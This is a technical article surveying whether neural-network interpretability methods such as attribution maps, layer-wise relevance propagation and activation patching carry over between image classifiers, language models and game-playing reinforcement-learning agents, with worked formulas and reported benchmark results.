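# Whether interpretability methods transfer between vision, language and reinforcement learning

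## What has to carry over when an explanation method changes domain?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the network's millions or billions of numbers (weights), so even its developers usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have built many methods for finding out afterwards. Some score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Others read information from the network's internal numbers, or overwrite those numbers and record what changes.

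Researchers developed most of these methods for one kind of network and later applied them to others. A network's domain is the kind of data and task its developers built it for. The domains here are vision, language and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act. A method that explains networks well in one domain can explain them badly in another without producing an error message.

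### Three networks

InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, takes a photograph as a grid of pixels and returns a score for each of about a thousand categories. The highest-scoring category is the label. Pixel values are continuous or nearly so, which means that a photograph with one pixel slightly darkened is still a photograph.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a paragraph, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Tokens are discrete, and no text lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the small changes that work on pixels have no direct equivalent.

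A small example from reinforcement learning (RL) is the agent that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained on CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision*. CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent's network receives one 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the screen, its observation, and outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each of nine actions, from which the software draws the next move. The value estimates future reward, with later reward counting for slightly less. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

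The agent's moves determine which image comes next, so its behaviour produces both the data it learns from and the data researchers later use to examine it. The consequences of a move can also come late. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues traced, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent, which has no memory, drifted too far right in mid-air and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it came back into view. An explanation of the last frame alone would miss the mistake.

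### Activations, features and superposition

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. One can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is a single entry in the list, at a layer where the architecture gives individual entries a special role. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a particular person in a sentence. The term is loosely defined. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit firmly to any of them.

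They do commit to a picture of how networks store features, in which each feature has its own direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two directions. One might expect a layer with two dimensions to hold two features at most. To test this, they trained a tiny network to squeeze five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them:

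$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the five feature strengths, $h$ is the two-number summary, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature also produces a weak signal for others, but rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU filters out much of the noise. A purely linear version of the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

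Superposition affects whether a method carries over to a new domain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw some neurons that cleanly matched single features, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Examining neurons one at a time may therefore teach a researcher a good deal about an image classifier but turn up mostly neurons that mix several features in a language model.

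Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream, the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. One could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a network with identical behaviour. Its individual coordinates therefore have no particular meaning, and researchers have to find meaningful directions some other way. The stream also receives output from many more neurons than it has dimensions, about 100 times as many by the halfway point of a 50-layer transformer. Residual image networks (ResNets) have a similar running total but apply nonlinear functions to it, so methods that split the stream into a plain sum of contributions are less well justified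 there.

### The five parts of a method

Most explanation methods involve five choices: what to use as the unit of input, how to represent absence or corruption, which output number to explain, what to assume about how the network encodes features, and how to test for success. The CoinRun study illustrates all five.

Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. They used integrated gradients, a method that compares an input with a reference input standing for "nothing there" and divides the difference in output among the parts. They applied it to a hidden layer instead of the raw pixels. Write the value as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A$ computes that layer's activations and $F$ does the rest of the work. The score for each activation is then the matching entry of

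$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In words, one moves the layer in a straight line from all zeros to its actual activations and adds up how much each entry contributes on the way. The scores sum exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$.

In "Understanding RL Vision", the unit of explanation is one position and one channel of a hidden layer. Absence is represented by a layer of zeros, which the researchers chose partly because its output, $F(0)$, was close to an average value estimate. The output being explained is the value, though the method would also work on the policy's output for any of the nine actions. The encoding assumption is that a few directions, extracted with a matrix factorisation, correspond to kinds of object. To test this, the researchers edited the weights to delete the "buzzsaw" direction and had the agent play 10,000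 levels. Failures from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable damage to the agent's other abilities. This is good evidence that the direction helps the agent detect buzzsaws, but making the buzzsaws truly invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network has other ways of detecting them.

All five choices look different in each domain:

| Part | Image classifier | Language model | RL agent |
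|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | A pixel or patch | A token | Part of an observation, at a particular time step |
| Absence or corruption | A black, grey or blurred area | A deleted, masked or substituted token | An altered observation, ideally one the environment could produce |
| Output number | The score of one category | The probability of one next token, or a gap between two | The probability of an action, the value, or the reward over an episode |
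| Encoding of features | Often single neurons or channels | Directions in the residual stream, probably in superposition | Depends on the architecture, and may include memory of earlier steps |
| Test of success | The category score drops when the important pixels go | The predicted token changes after an edit | Behaviour changes over many steps or many episodes |

Choosing which output number to explain is difficult when the model is an agent. A common approach is to find the parts of the image that suffice to reproduce the agent's actions. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that this explains the neural network more than the agent, and that it can place importance on irrelevant parts of the image. The objection has some merit, because two different actions can earn the same reward, and a method that must reproduce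 the exact action will then explain a choice that did not affect the reward.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

A claim that a method transfers can mean that the procedure runs on the new network, that its explanations are faithful there (they match what the network computes), or that it finds the same features as before. Researchers do not always say which they mean.

Getting a method to run in a new domain is largely an engineering problem. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that several of the main methods use the same operations of reading an activation, sometimes overwriting it, and observing the effect. Yet existing software tends to be built for transformer language models, with no way to represent an action or a step of the environment. Their library provides one interface to a range of world models, which are networks that predict how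 an environment will develop. They ran the full set of analyses on only one of these, I-JEPA, which takes no actions and predicts no rewards. The library therefore shows that much of the rewriting of software was avoidable, but not whether the analyses produce correct results about agents.

A method can run without giving faithful results even within a single domain. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The reference method is activation patching, which puts activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Because activation patching needs a new run for every replacement, researchers often use attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute. The estimate closely tracked the real effect on GR00T N1.7 but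 not on π0.5, especially in its early layers. Attribution patching produced numbers for both networks, and only the comparison with activation patching showed which were wrong.

Faithfulness also depends on exactly what someone claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the quantity they are after, the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can tell from one layer whether a language model is about to refuse a request. This shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Probes with high accuracy have sometimes found directions that fail to control behaviour when researchers intervene on them. Overwriting the activations (patching) gives better evidence, but only that an edit at that layer changes refusals under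 the conditions tested. Without these distinctions, a probing result on images and a patching result on text can look like the same finding about a "feature" when they are evidence for different claims.

It is harder still to establish whether two networks contain the same features or circuits (small sets of components that together produce a behaviour), because "same" needs a definition. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five: two components may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the network's weights. Trott tested depth and timing on attention heads (the transformer components that move information between tokens) that attend to the immediately preceding token. Across nine training runs at each of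 four model sizes, these heads appeared at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their depth varied a good deal more.

Those models shared an architecture family and a training set. Some of the comparisons stop making sense between domains. For example, there is no obvious way to equate 2 billion tokens of text with 2 billion frames of a video game. The most usable standard left is probably whether components do the same job and play the same part among neighbouring components. A method can also be perfectly faithful in two domains and find different features in each. That would count against the idea that networks converge on the same features, but not against the method.

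### Domain or architecture?

Changing the domain usually changes the architecture too, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. The classic image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, while language models are mostly transformers. If a method works on these classifiers but fails on a language model, the cause could be the text or the transformer.

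Some studies change only the domain or only the architecture. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose stayed with language but replaced transformers with recurrent networks, which carry a compressed summary of the earlier text from token to token. They tested steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output), a technique for reading predictions from intermediate layers, and a way of extracting knowledge from models trained to give false answers. Most of these methods worked on the recurrent networks, according to the summary their research group, EleutherAI, posted as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*.

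Feature visualisation failed on an agent trained to play CoinRun, although the agent, like the photo classifier InceptionV1, is a convolutional network that receives images. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds strongly. It gives recognisable patterns on InceptionV1, but beyond the agent's first layer it gave "featureless clouds of color", and no adjustment that Hilton and colleagues tried made a noticeable difference. They argue that the game demands little real vision, so the network relies on small configurations of pixels that behave unpredictably outside the game's narrow range of images.

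Hilton and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the game and architecture fixed. In agents trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the run and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The judges could partly guess which agent was which. Hilton and colleagues also call their general hypothesis that interpretable features need diverse training data "highly unproven". Still, the result makes it hard to attribute all differences in interpretability to architecture.

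Architectures have meanwhile become more similar. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that language-model methods extend to models combining images and text "with moderate adjustments", particularly where the two kinds of input are processed similarly. Describing the internal representation of an image patch in human terms remained difficult.

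### Traffic in both directions

The methods now most associated with language models have roots in vision. Sparse coding, which describes data as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, became well known in 1996, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it on patches of natural images to model cells in the visual cortex. The study of circuits began with image classifiers, when researchers at OpenAI looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons in *Zoom In* (2020). In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) also trace steering, the manipulation of internal concepts, back to computer vision.

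When they moved to language, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that details of the transformer required a rather different approach from the one that had worked on the image model InceptionV1. Superposition then gave researchers a reason to revive sparse dictionaries in the form of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers quickly adopted these for language models and have since brought them back to images, with less success so far. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this mainly to the difficulty of labelling visual concepts, which they address by using labels from a language model.

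In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observed that the great majority of work on networks' internal mechanisms had covered just three families: convolutional image models, text models built like BERT (a transformer from Google that fills in missing words), and text models built like GPT. They called the generality of the findings "a somewhat open question" and treated the transfer of methods separately from the transfer of conclusions. They cited some successful transfers of methods, including the work by Paulo and colleagues (which they described, apparently by mistake, as a transfer from convolutional networks). They had less evidence that conclusions transfer. Because so much of the research is on transformers, it is hard to tell which observations hold for networks in general and which are peculiar to that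 architecture.

None of the three families acts in an environment. Sharkey and colleagues add that research has concentrated on predictions at a single time step, although many capabilities unfold over several. This focus doesn't limit explanations of a photo classifier, which has only one step, but it excludes most of what one would want to explain about the CoinRun agent.

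## Do attribution maps work on text as they do on images?

Attribution maps show how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or as shading on the words of a film review. The common methods run on both images and text, and the best beat a random ordering by a wide margin on both. But text needs a different reference input, the network may need different rules for passing scores backward, and a method that does well on images can rank last on text.

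### Gradients, occlusion and LIME

The simplest maps use the gradient, the rate at which the output $f$ changes as one input number $x_i$ changes. Multiplying the two gives a score called gradient × input:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

On text, the calculation starts from each token's embedding, the initial vector that the model looks up for that token. Adding up the scores of the vector's entries gives the token's score.

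A gradient only describes tiny changes. Suppose the output rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map treats the input as irrelevant, although the output would collapse without it. SmoothGrad tries to get around such local quirks by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients, familiar from the CoinRun study, takes in the whole path from the reference input. For any reference $x'$, the score is

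$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As before, the scores sum to the difference in output, here $f(x) - f(x')$.

Occlusion needs no gradient. It removes a part of the input, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. Repeating this for each part gives leave-one-out scores. LIME instead removes many random subsets of the parts, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which parts are present. The weights are the scores. KernelSHAP is a variant of LIME that estimates Shapley values, which are the average effect of adding each part over all possible orders of adding the parts. All these methods need many runs of the network. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tested KernelSHAP on images with the pixels grouped into about 100 regions, and each map still took 2,000 samples.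 The paper left KernelSHAP out of its tests on large language models because of the computation required.

### What counts as "nothing"?

The choice of reference input can change the answer completely. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. From the reference $(0,0)$, the straight path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on this path, and the same holds with the inputs swapped:

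$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0.5$$

From the reference $(1,0)$, the path runs through $(1, \alpha)$ and $x_1$ never moves:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-1)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1-0)\int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 1$$

The method guarantees that both maps sum to 1, so the sum cannot show which reference is right. The scores $(0.5, 0.5)$ describe what the two inputs added compared with having neither, while $(0, 1)$ describes what $x_2$ added when $x_1$ was already there. Occlusion with zeros gives $(1, 1)$, since setting either input to zero makes the product zero.

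On images, a common reference is a black picture. A black pixel then equals its reference, like $x_1$ in the second calculation, so it scores zero however much the network relies on it. The map therefore can't show that the network relies on an owl's dark pupils, for example. With a grey reference, grey pixels score zero instead, which may do less harm. Achtibat and colleagues found that KernelSHAP produced less faithful maps on images with a reference value of 0 than with 0.5.

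A black image could be a real photograph, but a vector of zeros, its apparent counterpart in text, normally matches no token. Neither do the points between the zero vector and a real embedding, so integrated gradients on text averages the network's behaviour over inputs unlike anything in its training data. In models that add a position vector to each embedding, researchers must also decide whether to set only the word embedding to zero or the position vector as well.

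BERT learned to treat a mask token as a gap where some word belongs. If one masks "not" in "not a good film", the model can still infer from the context that a negation, or perhaps "such", stood there. Deleting the word leaves "a good film", a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, and moves every later word forward. GPT-style models usually have no mask token, so a researcher has to delete the word, substitute another or block the model's attention to it. Each method measures the effect of a different change, so they are unlikely to always rank the words in the same order.

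### The same tests on images and text

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applies the same attribution methods and faithfulness measures to image and text models. The image classifiers were five convolutional networks and four vision transformers, tested on 5,000 photographs. The five text models, all relatives of BERT, classified film reviews as positive or negative.

The study used five measures, including these four. One masks the most relevant parts of the input first and records how quickly the output falls. Another repeats this with the least relevant parts first and takes the area between the two curves. A third, infidelity, removes random parts and compares the actual drop in output with the drop the map predicts. A fourth averages the maps from many models and measures how closely each map resembles the average.

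The fifth measure, described only for images, provides a known right answer. It uses a model trained on images, some of which have a patch painted on and their labels changed, so that the model can predict those labels only by using the patch. A faithful map of such a model should highlight the patch. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, three attribution methods scored between 0.998 and 1.000, while random maps scored about 0.08. The test therefore catches useless maps, but it was not hard enough to distinguish between the three methods. A planted patch is also a far simpler cue than most of the cues a classifier normally uses.

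The measures agreed only weakly. The highest correlation between any two was 0.58, between the area measure and resemblance to the average map. Infidelity correlated with that resemblance at −0.59, which is about the same level of agreement because lower infidelity is better. At these levels, one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Masking the most relevant parts first had almost no correlation with either infidelity or resemblance to the average map. Which method is "the most faithful" therefore depends a good deal on the measure.

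Li and colleagues combined the measures into one score per model, and the table gives the scores for the transformers. They standardised the scores within each model, so only the order within a row is meaningful. Bidirectional explanations and generic attribution were designed for transformers. For bidirectional explanations, the table shows the better of two variants.

| Model | Bidirectional | Generic attribution | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | LIME |
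|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small (image) | 3.0 | −0.7 | −2.7 | −2.3 | – |
| ViT-base (image) | 2.6 | −1.8 | −1.9 | −0.8 | – |
| ViT-large (image) | 2.0 | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | – |
| MAE-ViT (image) | 4.9 | −5.7 | −3.1 | −1.0 | – |
| DistilBERT (text) | 2.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −5.1 | 1.0 |
| BERT-base (text) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −5.6 | 0.3 |
| BERT-large (text) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.1 | 3.5 |
| ERNIE 2.0 (text) | 1.3 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −3.7 | 1.9 |
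| RoBERTa (text) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.9 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The ranking of attribution methods differs between images and text. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on three of the four vision transformers but came last on every text model. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the right amount of noise to add to embeddings is hard to find. Bidirectional explanations came first on all four vision transformers but on only one text model. LIME's two wins on text are weaker evidence, because some of the measures remove parts of the input, as LIME itself does.

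All nine models are transformers, so architecture probably doesn't explain these differences, though the tasks also differed (a thousand categories versus two). The best method also varies between models within a domain. Three methods each ranked first on at least one of the five text models, and on the ResNets the best method changed between the 50-layer version and the deeper ones.

Achtibat and colleagues later found a similar reversal on larger models. They used a version of the area measure on which a random order scores about zero. Attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights through the layers, scored 1.31 on a vision transformer. On the language model LLaMa 2, it scored −0.64 for film reviews and −3.49 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. A negative score means that masking the supposedly least relevant words did more damage than masking the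 most relevant ones.

### How LRP broke on transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. The total should stay the same at every layer, a property called conservation, so that the final map divides the score among the pixels or words instead of just ranking them.

In an ordinary layer, let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$ (a weight times an activation), and $z_j$ the neuron's total. The epsilon rule gives each input its proportional share of the neuron's relevance $R_j$:

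$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, prevents division by zero. The rule gives noisy results when large contributions cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to a neuron with a total of 1 and a relevance of 1, their shares are 10 and −9. The gamma rule dampens this by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total. If the total is positive, it multiplies every positive contribution by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves the negative ones alone. Calling the results $c_{ij}$, each input again gets its proportional share:

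$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}\,R_j$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions 10 and −9 become 20 and −9. The shares become 20/11 and −9/11, or about 1.8 and −0.8, which still sum to 1.

Neither rule covers everything in a transformer. In attention, each token sends out a query, which the layer compares with a key from every token. A function called softmax turns the comparisons into weights $p_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the output for token $j$ is the weighted sum $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}x_i$. A token thus affects the output through its content and also through the weights. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what gradient × input does here. Under the simplifying assumption that the comparisons $q$ and the contents $x$ both average to zero, the relevance that leaves an attention head is

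$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $x'$ are the tokens that send the queries. The last term breaks conservation whenever the comparisons vary together with the contents. They usually will, because the network computes the comparisons from the contents. Some heads then receive too much relevance and others too little.

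Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread, does more damage:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance gets through the normalisation. This is because doubling every activation hardly changes the normalised output, so the gradient shows almost no effect from the activations as a whole.

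Ali and colleagues repaired attribution through the attention and normalisation layers by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants. In code, this means blocking gradients through those two quantities, then computing gradient × input as usual. Later papers call the method CP-LRP. Its drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation omits how the network computed its attention weights.

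AttnLRP keeps that part. It passes relevance through the softmax with a rule based on a linear approximation, where $x_i$ is a raw comparison, $s_i$ the resulting weight, and $R'$ the relevance arriving from above:

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Where the layer multiplies two activations, each gets half the relevance. Relevance passes through the normalisation step unchanged.

### Does AttnLRP use different rules for images and text?

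The attribution method AttnLRP uses the same rules for attention and normalisation in language models and vision transformers. For ordinary linear layers, it uses the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, because Achtibat and colleagues saw a lot of noise in the maps of vision transformers and none in those of language models. They suggest that the discrete nature of text may be the reason, but they did not test this. The value of $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

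On the area measure, CP-LRP scored 2.53 on a vision transformer with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. These scores suggest that nearly all the improvement on images came from the rule for linear layers. On LLaMa 2, where both methods used the epsilon rule, the new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.50 on film reviews and from 7.85 to 10.93 on Wikipedia. Someone who developed the method only on images could easily have concluded that the softmax rule added little.

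### Position as part of the input

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector $P_i$ to each embedding $E_i$. Others rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, noticed that earlier versions of LRP gave position no score of its own. They treat each input as a pair of token and position and divide the relevance between the two. With position vectors, position gets the share

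$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}$$

where $z_i$ is the sum of the two vectors. With rotations, position gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key, which they collect separately for each layer.

Bakish and colleagues' method made small gains over AttnLRP on language models. For LLaMa 3, a perturbation score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. Results on vision transformers were mixed. When they masked the least relevant patches first, predictions held up better with their method than with AttnLRP at all three model sizes, by about 4 points on average. AttnLRP did better in half the comparisons when they masked the most relevant patches first.

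Oddly, maps of positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP on text. Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries much of the signal. That may be right, but the rotated queries and keys in these models also depend on the word at each position, so "positional" relevance probably includes a good deal of content.

### When LRP and leave-one-out disagree

A word's LRP score may not reflect the effect of removing the word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why, starting with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP's half-and-half rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1x_2$, then splits the second 12 equally, for scores of $(6, 6, 12)$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are $(12, 6, 6)$. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input either way.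 Few people would want an explanation that depends on where the brackets go, although one could argue that LRP is supposed to describe the computation and not just the function.

A test on two small image networks confirmed that AttnLRP can give different maps for equivalent networks. The two networks had identical weights and outputs but multiplied their matrices in a different order, and their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be consistent across equivalent networks and still be inaccurate.

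On BERT with short film-review sentences, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out and AttnLRP had 0.22, which suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule introduces error. With full-length reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.26 and 0.25). Integrated gradients had a correlation close to zero in both cases.

However, leave-one-out is an unreliable standard for long texts. You and colleagues also masked words in order of relevance and measured the gap between starting with the least relevant and starting with the most relevant. On full-length reviews, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. A likely reason is that reviewers repeat their opinion of a film, so removing any one statement of it changes little. The study also removed inputs differently in the two domains, blocking attention to words but setting pixels to zero.

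### Newer image transformers

LRP can also break when it is moved from one vision architecture to another. Many recent vision transformers merge neighbouring patches, restrict attention to small windows or drop the softmax, and AttnLRP has no rules for these operations. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to five such networks, using plain gradients wherever a rule was missing. The relevance summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the output on the fifth, Swin-B.

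The maps still looked fine. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of images for Swin-B and in 80% to 93% for the other four models, so checking whether a map highlights the object would not have revealed the problem.

HiLRP sorts all the operations in these networks into four types and gives each a treatment that conserves relevance:

- Linear maps, including the merging of patches, use the gamma rule.
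- For products of two activations, one factor counts as fixed and all the relevance goes through the other.
- For normalisation and gating, the scaling factor counts as fixed.
- Operations that only rearrange activations pass relevance along unchanged.

For attention, this means returning to the CP-LRP approach. In tests, it retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule, although the softmax rule located objects better on a standard vision transformer.

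HiLRP conserves relevance almost exactly inside the network but much less well at the pixels, where relevance summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the output. At the low end, most of the prediction is missing from the map. The method has some independent support, since on three networks its maps correlated with sampled Shapley values at 0.42 to 0.53, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 for integrated gradients. The value of $\gamma$ still has to be tuned, and on one network it affected conservation as well as how the map looked.

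### Models that combine images and text

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns an image and a caption into two vectors and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. Nishankar and colleagues explained this score by holding the caption fixed and assigning all the relevance to the pixels. A photograph of a koala scored 0.33 with a matching caption and 0.20 with a caption about a car, and more of the positive relevance fell on the animal with the matching caption. Nishankar and colleagues present this as an illustration on a few clean photographs, not as a measurement.

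A pixel attribution map shows which parts of an image support a given caption. It doesn't score the caption's words or show which word goes with which part of the image. For example, suppose a model's score is $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the image contains a koala and $x_2$ is 1 if the caption contains "koala", and each is 0 otherwise. When both are present, holding the caption fixed means using the reference $(0,1)$, which gives all the credit to the image. Holding the image fixed gives it all to the caption. Using the reference $(0,0)$ gives attributions of $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ gets the same attributions even though its inputs don't interact.

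To tell these functions apart, one has to remove the parts separately and together:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This equals 1 for the product and 0 for the average. The problem extends beyond integrated gradients. You et al. cite a 2025 theoretical result that no method scoring features one at a time can faithfully explain polynomial functions of correlated inputs, and they take it as a reason to score groups of features instead.

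Other models mix the two kinds of input earlier, through cross-attention, in which tokens from one input send queries to the other. Here the choice of LRP rule affects whether the queries receive relevance. If the words of "What colour is the bus?" send the queries and the image patches supply the content, CP-LRP and HiLRP give the words no relevance through that layer, even though the words determined which patches the model used. The words can still receive relevance by other routes. AttnLRP passes relevance back to the queries, but its map still has only one score per word and one per patch.

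Nishankar and colleagues tested HiLRP on a network with cross-attention, and the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 98% of the time. But both of that network's inputs were patches of the same image, so the result provides little evidence about how words and pictures interact. The number of runs needed to measure that interaction directly depends on the model. The version of CLIP they used cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, so a ten-token caption makes 1,960 patch-token pairs. CLIP processes image and caption separately, so one can run the image part once with each patch removed and the caption part once with each token removed, about 206 extra runs in total, and then compare the resulting vectors with almost no further computation. A model with cross-attention between words and patches processes the two together, so each of the 1,960 pairs needs its own run.

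## Do attribution maps explain agents that act over time?

Attribution methods run on most game-playing agents with little modification, because these agents are also image networks. A map can show which pixels affect a single decision, but researchers usually want to explain a strategy that plays out over hundreds of frames. In several well-studied games, the maps suggested a strategy that the agent did not have. The most convincing results came from researchers who used a map to form a hypothesis and then changed the game or the network to test it.

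### Which number should the map explain?

An attribution map for an agent could explain any of several outputs. Many agents output both a policy and a value, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an early study of agents playing Atari 2600 games, drew a separate map for each. Deep Q-networks (DQNs) instead output a Q-value for each action. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

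A Q-value depends both on how good the situation is and on how good the action is. The advantage removes the first part by subtracting the value of the state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the Q-values for moving left and right are 50 and 49, and blacking out the displayed score lowers them to 20 and 19. A map of the Q-value will show the score as very important. But the Q-value for left is still higher by 1, so the agent still moves left, and a map of the advantage will show the score as having no importance. Both maps are correct, but someone who wants to know why the agent moved left needs the advantage map.

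Explaining an agent's choice of action, or its estimate of future reward, does not explain the reward it goes on to collect. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore explains three quantities separately: the probability of an action, the agent's expected return (its total future reward), and the agent's own estimate of that return. The expected return is the hardest to explain because hiding part of the input can change the agent's action and, with it, every later state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first uses a model of how the agent would act with some features hidden, then trains a second model to predict the resulting return.

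### Few claims came with an experiment

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used attribution maps of agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 of the 90 papers in their set. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, which for one of them was more maps from more runs of the game. Researchers had therefore tested just two of the claims by changing what the agent saw.

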